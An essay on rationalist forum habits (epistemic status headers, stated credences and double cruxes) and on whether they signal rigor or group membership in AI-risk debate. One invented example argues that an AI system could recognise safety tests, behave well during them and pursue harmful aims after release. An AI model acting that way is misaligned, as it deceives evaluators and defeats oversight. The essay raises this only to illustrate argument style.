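# Epistemic status headers, stated credences and cruxes: rigor and group style in rationalist debate about AI risk

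## What the practices are and what critics say of them

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately and who write, mostly online, about how to do it. Its central forum is LessWrong, started in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence (AI). Three habits are common in posts there. Authors begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how far to trust what follows. They put percentages on their beliefs. When they disagree, they try to name the "crux", the underlying belief that causes the disagreement. Members value these habits as aids to honest argument, but critics, many of them members, suspect that they have also become a house style.

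Activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and activity has since recovered, according to the EA Forum. The EA Forum, which runs on LessWrong's software, is the equivalent site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A commenter on the forum post *You should not like being smarter than the average human* thinks the shared software has shaped the forum's culture, including an expectation that good criticism will be long. Another commenter there puts the overlap between the two communities at under half.

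Both forums matter to the debate about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The lead administrator's guide for new users of LessWrong has a section for people who arrive because of AI. *Rat Traps* (2024), a critical essay by Sheon Han, a long-time reader of rationalist blogs, credits the genre with outsized influence in Silicon Valley. Han recalls that an attentive reader could almost watch the group that became Anthropic, now a leading AI developer, come together. How people argue also matters unusually much in this debate, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to consult and readers rely on their impression of how carefully an author has thought.

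### Headers and credences

An epistemic status header is a note at the top of a post in which the author says how confident they are, and on what basis. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, uses a definition from Urban Dictionary that covers the author's confidence, the reputation they would stake on the post and the tests that the thesis has passed. "I am 70% sure" states a level of confidence, while "This is the textbook view" and "I spent forty hours on this" give grounds for confidence, which two readers may reasonably weigh differently.

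In *Epistemic Status*, Chris Krycho explains that he copied epistemic status headers from the rationalists for his own website because people, afraid of losing face, write with more confidence than they have, which leads to hot takes and loud arguments. A header lets an author state their doubts once, at the top, and write the rest plainly. Devon Zuegel, in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, describes first using headers as a "hack" for publishing half-baked ideas, and still considers the practice honest and useful. The header on that post reports low-to-medium effort, a spoken draft and one read-through for minor edits, which is much more informative than "fairly confident" would have been.

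A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability, such as 20%. Advocates favor stating credences first of all because words hide disagreement. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of a handbook on reasoning, Duncan Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he then found that some meant a 20% chance and others an 80% chance.

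Credences also let readers check a person's confidence against events. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone makes ten claims at 80% and eight turn out true, the record fits perfect calibration. If only five turn out true, it suggests overconfidence. But ten claims are too few to show much, since someone whose "80%" claims come true only 60% of the time will still get eight or more out of ten right about one time in six. A person can also be perfectly calibrated without insight, by quoting the average rate for every question and never telling one case from another.

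A single claim about a single event has no calibration. This makes it hard to assess p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is often left unspecified. Readers can judge such a number only by the reasons given for it and by the author's record on other questions.

### Cruxes and the double crux procedure

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's view on the question in dispute. It differs from a premise because an author may list five premises and keep the conclusion after losing three of them, and because a crux may never have appeared in the argument. A double crux is a crux that both sides share. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops, developed a procedure for finding one and published an account of it.

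CFAR illustrates the double crux with school uniforms. Suppose Ana thinks middle-school students should wear them and Ben thinks they should not. They look for a second statement on which they also disagree, such as that uniforms soften class distinctions because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. This statement is a double crux if Ana would change her mind about uniforms on learning that it is false, and Ben would change his on learning that it is true. Whether it turns out to be true or false, only one of them has to change their mind, and that person has said in advance that they would.

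The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference of degree will do, as when one person puts 60% on a claim and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. The two define their terms, pick a test case and, where they can, talk about actions. CFAR would drop the question whether someone should be more outgoing and ask whether they should have greeted Steve at the office yesterday.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person searches for their own cruxes alone and then compares lists, or the two work together, saying what it would take to make them stop believing a claim.
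4. Test the candidate, which CFAR calls "resonating". Each imagines B settled one way and then the other, and notices whether their view of A would really shift.
5. Repeat, going from B to a further statement C if necessary, until they reach something that they can look up or test.

Arithmetic can show how much of a disagreement a crux explains. Suppose Ana and Ben both give uniforms a 90% chance of being worthwhile if B is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Ana is 90% sure of B and Ben is 20% sure. Ana's credence in uniforms is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and Ben's is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. The entire gap comes from B, and settling B would bring them both to 90% or both to 10%. If the 90% and 10% were instead 55% and 45%, settling B would move each of them by less than ten points, and B could explain a gap of at most ten points. B would then bear on the question without being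 a crux.

CFAR says participants must be ready to be wrong, assume good faith, be convinced that the question has an answer, and be curious. It warns that an angry opponent will hear a request to discuss "underlying reasons" as a trap. It also concedes that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of its teaching. Some people cannot break their position down any further, and others have about eight supporting beliefs, of which any five would be enough to support their position. CFAR advises people in such cases to say so and carry on.

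Sabien labels the handbook chapter on double crux "Preliminary/tentative" and makes the label informative by acknowledging that the technique rests on informal theories and has had no formal study. A commenter on the chapter recalls rationalists who debated whether a surgeon was cutting correctly although none of them knew any medicine. They looked for cruxes among their existing beliefs and never opened a textbook. Another reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of CFAR's account, *Double crux*, suspects that the crux itself may do little and that people benefit mainly from having something to work at other than winning. The first comment is an anecdote and the second is a guess, but if the guess is right, an author who lists cruxes in a post without a partner gets little of the benefit.

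### Two published codes

In 2023 two members wrote down what they thought good discussion requires. Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* warns that good discussion takes energy, then gives ten guidelines. Writers should avoid plainly false statements, separate what they observed from what they inferred, and make their rough level of confidence clear. They should make claims that evidence could refute, or admit when they haven't. They should also aim to converge on the truth, consider at least two hypotheses, and avoid equivocating. They should restate opponents' views carefully, let opponents reword a clumsy first attempt, and take the most care when describing what is going on in someone else's mind.

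Sabien illustrates how to express confidence with a speaker who moves from "That'll never happen" to "really unlikely" to an admittedly rough guess of under ten percent. Speakers may offer vague intuitions if they flag them.

Rob Bensinger followed with a companion list, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*. It overlaps with Sabien's but opens with a general call to seek the truth, then a rule that people answer arguments with arguments and never with threats or violence. Bensinger also asks people to avoid misleading anyone, to let others challenge one small point without suspecting them of disloyalty, to consider rival hypotheses and to use concrete language. He presents stating rough probabilities as a corollary of using concrete language, and attention to cruxes as a corollary of keeping a conversation's purpose in view, but neither list includes epistemic status headers.

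Sabien based his guidelines on about a dozen communicators he judged unusually good, including Yudkowsky and Bensinger, and wrote down what set their way of talking apart. He claims that these habits help people find the truth, and they may well do so, but a code made this way also describes how admired members of a group speak. *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, an essay replying to both Sabien's and Bensinger's codes, grants that most of the advice is sensible but objects to the label. It argues that the laws of probability apply to all discussion that achieves anything, just as physics explains why any motor works or fails, and nobody speaks of "physicist motors" as a separate kind. A commenter on the essay allows that some kinds of discussion might reliably lead people to true beliefs while looking very different from what Sabien and Bensinger describe, but doubts that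 trials and debates do so as well as the essay suggests.

### One argument, written twice

An invented example helps to separate what the habits add from how they sound. Here is a short argument about AI risk in plain prose:

> A company should not release an AI system just because it passes its safety tests. A capable system can often tell a test from ordinary use, and training rewards it for behaving well in tests. A system with harmful aims could therefore pass every test and act on those aims after release.

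And here is the same argument with a header, credences and a crux:

> *Epistemic status: fairly confident. I wrote this in an afternoon and have never run such tests myself.*
>
> I put 70% on the claim that a company should not release an AI system just because it passed its safety tests. A capable system can often tell a test from ordinary use, and training rewards it for behaving well in tests. A system with harmful aims could therefore pass every test and act on those aims after release. I put 30% on a leading developer withdrawing a released system before 2029 because of dangerous behavior that its tests missed. My crux is whether systems can tell tests from ordinary use. If researchers showed that they cannot, I would accept passing the tests as sufficient reason to release a system.

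The reasoning in both versions is the same, nearly word for word, so anyone who finds the second more convincing is responding to the visible signs of careful reasoning around the argument.

Some of those markers are informative. The plain version left out that the author spent an afternoon on the work and lacks experience, and both facts should lower a reader's trust a little. The crux is more useful because it identifies the premise that matters most to the author and a finding that would change their mind, so a critic knows what to challenge. "Fairly confident" adds almost nothing, since readers would assume that of anyone who makes an unqualified recommendation.

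The 30% is a forecast of an event with a date, so anyone can check later whether it happened and add the result to the author's record. The forecast is only loosely tied to the argument, though, because a system could hide its aims so well that no developer ever withdraws it. The 70% is attached to a recommendation, which no event will ever settle. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Communicate your epistemic status shifts* argues that a claim that some action is worth taking already accounts for the chance of failure, so a further percentage has no clear meaning. The commenter would prefer that the author name the uncertain assumption the case depends on and give a credence for that. In the example, this would be a credence that systems can tell tests from use, which the author never gives.

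### Three claims and a practical question

Complaints about the rationalist manner tend to run together claims that need different evidence. Nobody appears to have tested all of them at once.

Critics say the practices signal membership, because readers infer from an epistemic status header that the writer belongs to the community. Han considers the header a novel technique when Scott Alexander used it on his blog Slate Star Codex, but says fans then "pillaged" it. Han now suggests selling a bingo card of the community's vocabulary. Headers can signal membership and still all be honest, just as Latin plant names help botanists recognize one another and still identify the right plants.

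**Compliance can be hollow, meaning that people follow the form of a standard without doing the work behind it.** One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Feature idea epistemic status* mostly ignores headers because authors use them to show how witty they are. Defenders of the practices accept this risk, and Sabien's own code distinguishes performative "verbal gymnastics" from a sincere concern for accuracy. Hollow compliance does not depend on group identity, since authors could fill in headers out of habit on a site where everyone did so and nobody saw them as a sign of membership.

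*Communicate your epistemic status shifts* quotes the journalist Ezra Klein from a 2021 podcast. He describes posts that carry "60%" at the top and then argue very aggressively for 5,000 words. He thinks people make up many such percentages, and he fears that readers take the number as proof that the author is self-critical and become less skeptical. Even if he is right about authors, he could be wrong about readers, since empty headers do little harm if everyone ignores them.

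**They lead readers to discount outsiders.** The outsider discount is the credibility an argument loses merely because it lacks the group's markers. Han observes that rationalists write for insiders and that people resist persuasion by anyone who does not speak their dialect. If that is true of outsiders reading rationalists, it may also be true of rationalists reading outsiders. An economist or civil servant with a sound objection to a claim about AI would then get less of a hearing than the objection deserves.

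The claim that readers discount posts without these markers does not follow from the other two claims. A community could use headers as a badge of membership and still judge outsiders' posts fairly. It could also write every header honestly and carefully, and for that reason come to treat a missing header as a sign of carelessness. Some discount might be reasonable if posts without markers are worse on average. Critics object to any discount that remains when the arguments are equally good, which could be measured with paired examples like the one above.

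Members have proposed several ways to keep the practices from becoming a formality. *Epistemic Effort*, a LessWrong post, proposes that authors report what they did to check an idea. It suggests setting a five-minute timer and trying to refine or refute the idea, so that filling in the label prompts some checking. The EA Forum post that quotes Klein recommends reporting how far one's confidence has moved, and why, instead of a bare percentage. The contributor who ignores most headers would like a standard field with a fixed vocabulary, which would leave less room for jokes.

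All of these reforms address people who adopt the practices without doing the work behind them. They would not help the economist or the civil servant, and a successful reform could make their position worse, because the more reliably headers reflect real work, the more readers will conclude from a missing one.

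## Theory: what a marker of rigor tells a reader

A reader of a post about AI risk has to guess how much care went into the argument from a header, a percentage or a named crux. Each of these is a signal, a visible act from which others infer something they cannot see. Economists have worked out conditions that make such an inference sound without requiring anyone to be honest.

### When a signal works

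In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considers an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education they have. In his example, education does not make anyone better at the job. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 in money, time and effort, and the more productive ones half as much.

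Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied that long would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better to take the 1 without studying. A more productive applicant keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they study. The employer finds that the educated hires are the more productive ones and has no reason to change the rule. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. Below 1, the less productive would study too, and above 2 nobody would.

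To distinguish careful authors from careless ones, a marker must be a greater burden for careless authors, and the credibility it earns must be worth the burden for careful authors but not for careless ones. If the marker is equally easy for everyone, everyone who wants the credibility will use it.

The threat of punishment can also deter false claims. Writing "I spent forty hours on this" takes a few seconds whether or not it is true. Suppose the false claim gains an author 10 units of reputation and exposure would take away 100. Lying then raises the author's reputation on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. An honest author risks almost nothing by making the same claim, so the threat of exposure discourages false signals, as tuition and study do in the job market.

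Spence built his model for people, such as job seekers, who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate reporting. Among regulars, reputation can replace a costly signal. A forum has both kinds of author. A regular who writes "I checked every calculation" could lose their reputation if a commenter finds an error, while someone who posts only once has little at stake. Readers therefore have less reason to believe the same words from a newcomer, and an outsider who learns to write headers will not automatically get the credit a member gets for them.

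The model also shows how a marker can survive even when it gives readers no information. Suppose half the applicants are of each type, and the employer assumes that anyone without a certain small amount of education is worth 1 and pays everyone else the average, 1.5. If that education costs less than 0.5, even the less productive will get it. It then no longer distinguishes the two types, but any applicant who skipped it would be paid only 1. This holds even if the education costs both types the same. A forum could get stuck in the same way, with every author adding a header only because leaving it out looks bad.

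Mistaken beliefs can also survive if they prevent the experience that would correct them. An employer whose beliefs drive a group into another labor market never gets that experience. Likewise, a reader who skips every post without a header never finds out how many were good.

Readers can also treat two groups differently when the groups have the same ability. Spence imagines men and women with the same abilities and the same costs of education, and an employer who requires 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women before paying a wage of 2. Both rules predict productivity accurately, so both can last. But after the cost of education, a productive man keeps 1.45 and an equally productive woman only 1.05. The employer judges each applicant as an average member of a visible group, and productive men and women have settled into getting different amounts of education. Readers who accept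 a one-line header from a member of their group but expect credentials or a lot of data from a stranger may have come to do so in the same way, without disliking strangers.

Markers of rigor matter less to a reader who can judge the argument directly. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) extends the signaling model to firms with differing amounts of direct information about workers. Some able workers then skip the signal, and the better-informed firms hire them at a profit. By analogy, a machine learning researcher could recognize a good argument about safety tests that others ignore because it has no epistemic status header. If the outsider discount exists, it should be largest among readers who know least about the subject.

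### What headers, credences and cruxes cost

The statements in an epistemic status header differ in how much an author risks by making them falsely, because specific false statements are easier to catch. Anyone can write "fairly confident" without risk, and careless authors may write it sincerely, since people who have not checked an argument often do not know what they missed. "I have read the three papers this post relies on" is also easy to write, but a commenter who knows the papers can expose a false claim with one question.

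When an author admits that they wrote a post in an afternoon and lack relevant experience, the admission is easier to believe if it makes them look worse, because people rarely lie for that purpose. But where readers admire modesty, an admission of weakness can improve an author's standing overall, so careless authors have the same reason as everyone else to write one.

Spence adds that a signal can fail, even if its cost differs between applicants, when it is available only in the wrong amounts. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would not distinguish the productive applicants, and three would cost even them too much. Markers of rigor have a similar gap, since a one-line header takes seconds and a full literature review takes months. A sign of moderate care would have to take an amount of effort between the two.

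A scored series of credences is a good signal of rigor, whereas anyone can state a single credence. Suppose half of a set of events will happen. A careful author can sort them into those with an 80% chance and those with a 20% chance. A careless author imitates the style and says 80% or 20% at random. Each forecast's score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. The careful author averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The imitator averages 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by admitting ignorance and saying 50% every time.

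Imitation therefore carries a penalty, but only if someone scores many forecasts. On a single forecast, the careful author lands on the right side of 50% four times in five and the imitator half the time, so one success is weak evidence of care. A p(doom) is also a single forecast, and if the worst outcome happens, there may be nobody alive to score it. As a signal of care, it is about as easy to fake as "fairly confident", though its precision may make it look harder to fake.

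Naming a crux comes closer to Spence's condition. A careful author has usually already worked out which premise the conclusion depends on and can write it down in a minute. A careless author has to work that out now or invent a crux. Inventing one is easy if the author picks a claim that everyone accepts or that nobody can test, because they will never have to keep the promise to change their mind. Still, a reader can partly check a crux by removing the premise from the post's argument and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. A reader who knows the subject can do this well, and a partner in a double crux conversation can question the author about it immediately. A reader who doesn't know the subject may see only that the post names a crux.

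### One header, two inferences

An invented example shows how much a reader might learn from a header about an author's care, and how much about membership in the rationalist community. Of 400 authors, half are members (insiders) and half are not (outsiders), and half of each group is careful. Careful insiders use headers 80% of the time and careless insiders 40%. Only 5% of outsiders use them, careful or not, because outsiders hardly know the custom. In a second version, careless insiders have copied the habit and use headers 75% of the time.

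| | Header | No header | Header, after copying | No header, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful insiders | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Careless insiders | 40 | 60 | 75 | 25 |
| Careful outsiders | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| Careless outsiders | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| Share who are careful | 65% | 43% | 52% | 49% |
| Share who are insiders | 92% | 30% | 94% | 19% |

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign points to a trait by dividing the share of people with the trait who show the sign by the share of people without the trait who show it. A ratio of 1 means the sign is not evidence either way. Before any copying, 42.5% of careful authors and 22.5% of careless ones use a header, so the header is some evidence of care, with a ratio of about 1.9. It is very strong evidence of membership, because 60% of insiders and 5% of outsiders use one, a ratio of 12.

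A reader who ignores group membership will misjudge authors who post without a header. Of the 270 such authors, 115 are careful, so the reader will give each a 43% chance of being careful. The right figure is 50% for an outsider, because outsiders leave out headers whether they are careful or not, and 25% for an insider. The reader's 43% blends the two. It is below 50% only because sixty careless insiders left out their headers, so the reader underrates careful outsiders by seven percentage points because of what insiders do.

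Applying the same rule to everyone is enough to produce this mistake, even in a reader with no bias against outsiders. The remedy in the example is to notice who is writing, which goes against the common advice to ignore the author and judge the post.

Once copying spreads among insiders, a header raises an insider's chance of being careful from 50% to only 52%, compared with 67% before. The ratio for care falls to about 1.06. The ratio for membership rises to 15.5, because more insiders use headers and outsiders have not copied them. The header is now almost entirely a shibboleth, a word or habit that shows who belongs to a group.

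Copying also leaves readers almost no reason to discount outsiders. A reader who takes the copying into account will give an author without a header a 49% chance of being careful, one point below the right figure for an outsider. A reader who learned to trust headers early on and never updated will still give 43%, and will overrate every insider who has a header. If hollow compliance hurts outsiders in this example, it does so through readers who are slow to notice it.

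A successful reform, by contrast, hurts outsiders directly. If careless insiders cut their use of headers from 40% to 10%, perhaps because the community starts to punish empty ones, the header becomes an excellent sign of care among insiders. But 300 authors now have no header, and 115 of them are careful. A reader who ignores membership will therefore give each of the 300 a 38% chance of being careful, down from 43%, although the right figure for an outsider is still 50%.

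These results assume that care is equally common in both groups. If 70% of insiders and 30% of outsiders were careful, a reader who ignored membership would give an author without a header a 33% chance of being careful, which is slightly too high for outsiders. Membership itself would then be evidence of care, with a likelihood ratio of 2.3, compared with 2 for the header among insiders. So showing that headers mark membership is not enough to show that readers are wrong to be impressed by them. The community would still need evidence that its members are more careful than other people, since many groups believe that about themselves.

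### What shared terms are good for

Shared vocabulary has uses unrelated to status or loyalty. When a writer uses the word "crux", readers can infer that the writer will probably understand a reply about double cruxes, credences or calibration, so a commenter can make a point in one line that would otherwise take a paragraph. The same word may also announce an alliance, but that is a separate use.

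Technical terms can also express distinctions that ordinary speech blurs. "Group" and "set" are interchangeable in everyday talk, but they mean different things to a mathematician, and confusing them would make a proof fail. Similarly, "calibration" means something different from accuracy, since a forecaster can often be right and still be badly calibrated. Some terms are valuable because they evoke a vivid story, as when someone compares a hesitant colleague to Hamlet.

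Some terms save readers much more effort than others. "Likelihood ratio" replaces a sentence that most people would have to read twice. "Epistemic status" replaces "how sure I am and why", a phrase that is hardly longer and that anyone can understand. Efficiency is a strong defense of the first term but a weak one of the second, which helps readers mainly by giving them a standard place to look for how sure the writer is and why.

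Skeptics of jargon reply that people who coin terms have mixed incentives. A clear term helps newcomers, but an opaque one lets the people who have mastered it stand out. On this view, a growing stock of special words suggests that a community has turned inward. It could equally suggest that the community is making finer distinctions, as happens in any growing science. One test is to translate a post into plain words and see what is lost. If the translation is only a little longer and loses nothing, the special terms mostly served to signal the author's membership in the group.

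### How a standard becomes a ritual

Yudkowsky warned against empty markers of rigor before LessWrong existed. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), he describes a student who is asked why the far side of a metal plate feels warmer than the side next to a radiator. The student tries a phrase remembered from the semester, "because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky calls this a password because the student says it to get a gold star and expects nothing in particular to happen to the plate. A student with a real hypothesis could predict what a thermometer should read next.

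*Science as Attire* (2007), which Yudkowsky published a day later, turns from the classroom to group membership. He suspects that most people who say "because of evolution" do so to join the scientific in-crowd, and would say "because of intelligent design" just as happily if the in-crowd did. In his view, they wear the belief as attire, like a lab coat. He tests a belief by asking which future experiences it rules out, and if it rules out none, it is only attire. The same test applies to credences, so an author who puts 30% on some disaster should be able to name something they expect that a person at 5% does not. One reader of the post complains that many self-described rationalists wear evolutionary psychology as attire.

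Another reader objected to the password argument, saying that people learn a language by copying words. A pupil who repeats a word without understanding it may be taking the first step toward learning its meaning. This is a fair point about newcomers, since someone who writes a header because everyone else does may later learn what it is for. Distinguishing such a learner from a permanent imitator would require looking at the author's posts over time.

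Ritualization is the process by which such hollow compliance becomes normal, and rewards are one cause of it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. A popular version of Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Headers may start as a by-product of care. If readers then reward headers with trust, authors will add more of them without taking more care, as careless insiders do in the second half of the table, and this can happen without anyone lying.

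Avoiding blame can also be reason enough to adopt a procedure. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations often adopt a procedure because society regards it as rational, whether or not it works. The procedure makes them look proper and protects them from criticism, and they would look negligent without it. A company puts up No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them. A firm attaches econometric analyses to its plans, which reassure investors even if nobody reads, understands or believes them. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

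What the organization says it does then diverges from what its staff actually do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Close inspection would reveal the gap, so everyone has a reason to avoid such inspection. The organization makes its goals vague and drops figures on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals come to treat patients instead of curing them, and schools come to produce students instead of learning. People inside and outside the organization maintain confidence in it by assuming good faith and overlooking anomalies.

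The theory also suggests that ritual should take hold where quality is hard to inspect. A customer can inspect a car, so a carmaker depends at least partly on making good ones. It is much harder to inspect a high school graduate and prove the school at fault, so schools depend more on following accepted forms. Arguments about AI catastrophe are more like the graduate, because few readers can test the conclusion. This makes an accepted form of argument more valuable to authors and makes it harder for readers to judge the argument apart from its form. A credence can even serve the same purpose as the manager's econometric analysis, because someone who said 30% can call the forecast reasonable whether or not the event happens.

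Authors can adopt the form without being cynical. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argue that in highly structured fields, individual attempts to deal rationally with uncertainty often make the field as a whole more uniform. A new author who is unsure what a good post looks like will sensibly copy posts that other people admired. When many authors do this, posts become more alike, and the admired features spread to authors who don't know the reasons for them.

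The comparison with organizations is limited because a forum post has no managers to shield it from inspection, and any reader can ask in the comments why the author chose 70%. If headers had become ceremony in Meyer and Rowan's sense, such questions would be rare or would seem rude, and the community's norm of assuming good faith could have that effect. Meyer and Rowan also do not treat ceremony as fraud. In their account, people who publicly commit to a form may make an honest effort behind the scenes, and they take no position on whether ceremonial organizations do better or worse overall.

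Checking can itself become a ritual. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how, from the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argues that auditors often examine an organization's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself, so an audit can succeed on its own terms while the public learns little about quality. In other cases the audit makes the work worse, as staff come to value whatever is easy to audit. A forum that checked only whether each post had a properly completed header would risk both outcomes. Not everyone accepts Power's broader diagnosis, and Maltby (2007) titled a reply *There is no such thing as audit society*.

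The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public officials came to rely so heavily on quantification largely because their position was weak. Experts who trusted one another and enjoyed public respect preferred to use their judgment. British actuaries in the 1850s, for example, resisted attempts to replace their discretion with fixed rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, faced hostile railroads, utilities and rival agencies. It developed increasingly uniform methods for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and harbors because it had to satisfy people who did not trust it.

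In Porter's history, then, people use numbers to persuade outsiders, whereas critics of rationalist writing say that credences mostly impress insiders. The difference lies in how people produce the numbers. A cost-benefit figure appeals to a distrustful stranger because it comes from a published rule, and the stranger can apply the rule and object to a step. A credence reports the author's judgment without such a rule, so a stranger who distrusts that judgment gains little from seeing it as a percentage. A record of past forecasts could persuade the stranger, because anyone can score it without sharing the author's outlook. Without that record, a credence looks like one of Porter's numbers, but accepting it requires the kind of trust that the actuaries wanted.

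### When style costs someone a fair hearing

Readers can discount a sound argument because of its form. Edge's *When 'Scienciness' Is the Enemy of Actual Science* (2010) recalls that educated Europeans in the 1680s thought a scientific explanation had to show matter pushing on matter. Newton's theory of gravity let the sun act on the earth without touching it, which sounded to them like a return to medieval superstition. Their demand for contact was partly a matter of style, but it was also a substantive view about how nature works. But people who enforce a style usually think it reflects something real.

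Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint in *Science as Attire*, on behalf of people who worried about AI. He had met people who would happily discuss machines a little smarter than humans but dismissed strongly superhuman AI as "pseudoscience". He writes that they had no theory of intelligence that set an upper limit, and were only noticing that the idea resembled apocalyptic literature. In 2007 the rationalists were the outsiders, and their arguments sounded wrong to readers used to another genre. Today an economist could make the same complaint if LessWrong readers gave their objection little consideration because it lacked a stated credence.

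A reader of that post replied that judging by genre can be sensible. Science has earned its reputation with medicines and moon landings, the reader argued, so people who will never study it do well to trust scientists by default. This defense applies to readers who cannot assess an argument themselves, and it depends on a track record. It is weaker for expert readers, who could assess the argument, and for a style that does not yet have such a record.

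In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Her main example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which refuses to believe Tom Robinson because he is Black. Prejudice of that kind affects a person in work, law and politics. Fricker also allows for narrower cases. If journal referees have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method, researchers who use it lose credibility with those referees and perhaps with nobody else.

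The outsider discount resembles the case of the referees more than the case of the jury. An economist who gets a cool reception on one forum can publish elsewhere and may have more public standing than anyone who replied. On Fricker's account, a simple error is also not an injustice. The reader who gives 43% when the right figure is 50% has made a statistical mistake and would correct it after seeing the table. The discount becomes prejudice if the reader keeps applying it after good evidence that outsiders are just as careful. The wrong is more serious where fluency in the style depends on class, nationality or schooling, because readers who screen for the style also screen for those things.

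Political theorists had raised that worry about public debate. Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that the norms of deliberation favor formal, general and dispassionate speech, which is how well-educated people learn to talk. Others may be included in the discussion and still find that nobody takes their contributions seriously, which she later called internal exclusion. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count, alongside argument, as ways of making a point. Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), drew on research into American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and lead the discussion. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people state their own perspective without having to frame it as a contribution to agreement.

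A civil servant might express a view of an AI safety law by telling a story instead of stating a probability or a crux. In the story, companies under an earlier inspection regime learned the inspectors' schedule and cleaned up the day before. This is evidence about how such laws fail. A patient reader could turn it into a premise and even put a credence on it, but a hurried reader would see only an anecdote. Young argues that people who lack the favored style have to do the work of translating, and that their listeners could do some of it.

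A good argument for explicit standards is that every community has some idea of what a serious contribution sounds like, and abolishing the written rules leaves the unwritten ones in place. An outsider can learn to write an epistemic status in a few minutes, which is much easier than acquiring the right accent or the right friends. A debate that rewarded stories and rhetoric would also favor some people, namely those who perform well. Young did not want to abolish argument, so her position allows headers and credences as long as readers do not require them.

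A standard that is easy to learn may still be riskier for some people to follow than for others. An admired author who opens with "I wrote this in an afternoon and may be badly wrong" loses little, because readers already expect the work to be good. The same sentence from an unknown author gives a busy reader a reason to stop reading. Established authors can therefore use the header at little risk whether or not they took care over the post, while unknown authors have a reason to leave it out even when it would be true.

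## The forum record: headers and p(doom) in use

The epistemic status header began as one blogger's way of labeling old writing with a fixed vocabulary. Other authors later turned it into a line of free text. LessWrong members have argued publicly about whether the free text still informs readers, and have had a similar argument about p(doom).

### From fixed tags to free text

The blogger muflax gave each text on a personal website an "epistemic state", which showed whether muflax still believed the text, believed part of it or had never believed it. In *Epistemic State* (2011), muflax explains that some of the old texts no longer matched what muflax thought. Deleting them seemed wrong, but readers might mistake an unmarked text for a current opinion. An author who disowns an old essay admits a change of mind in public, which is a better sign of honesty than claiming to be "fairly confident"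 about a new one.

In *About This Website*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern credits muflax with the idea and describes a more finely graded version. Gwern kept muflax's labels for fiction, emotional writing and plain logs of events, and chose eight terms for everything else: "certain", "highly likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely", "highly unlikely", "remote" and "impossible". According to quanticle, a LessWrong member who traced the custom's history, the list comes from the vocabulary of US intelligence reports. It partly solves the problem that Sherman Kent found at the CIA, because readers can see that "likely" ranks above "possible", but Gwern's page attaches no percentages.

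Gwern uses the tag to express how well-supported an essay is, or how likely its ideas are to be right. These can differ. An essay that predicts delays on a large construction project from a single anecdote has weak support, but it is probably right. Separate tags show whether a page is notes, a draft or finished, and rank the importance of the topic from 0 to 10. Gwern's 2026 style guide, written mainly for AI language models, still prescribes the same words for probabilities but asks for otherwise unhedged prose.

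Others copied the scale directly. Rice's *Belief* credits both Gwern and muflax and uses the same eight words. Rice argues that publishing an idea implies believing it strongly enough to publish, which makes writers avoid unconventional ideas. A tag removes most of that implication, though readers may still think less of someone for airing an "unlikely" idea. Rice also asks how often each label should appear. A site where everything fell between "likely" and "certain" would resemble an ordinary blog, whose author publishes only what they believe. The question applies to any author who uses headers, since readers learn little from a scale if the author never uses its lower half.

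Scott Alexander's headers on Slate Star Codex had no fixed scale. They ranged from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original", so a single line could cover both quality and originality. Maggie Appleton, who describes the custom on her website, counts Alexander among the earliest well-known bloggers to use it. According to quanticle, he took the idea from Gwern and used it mostly as a disclaimer on very speculative posts. Gwern's and Rice's pages confirm the earlier borrowings, but quanticle is the only source for this one. Secondhand accounts of the custom can also be wrong in details, as when Appleton describes Gwern's ratings as numerical, although his scale consists of words.

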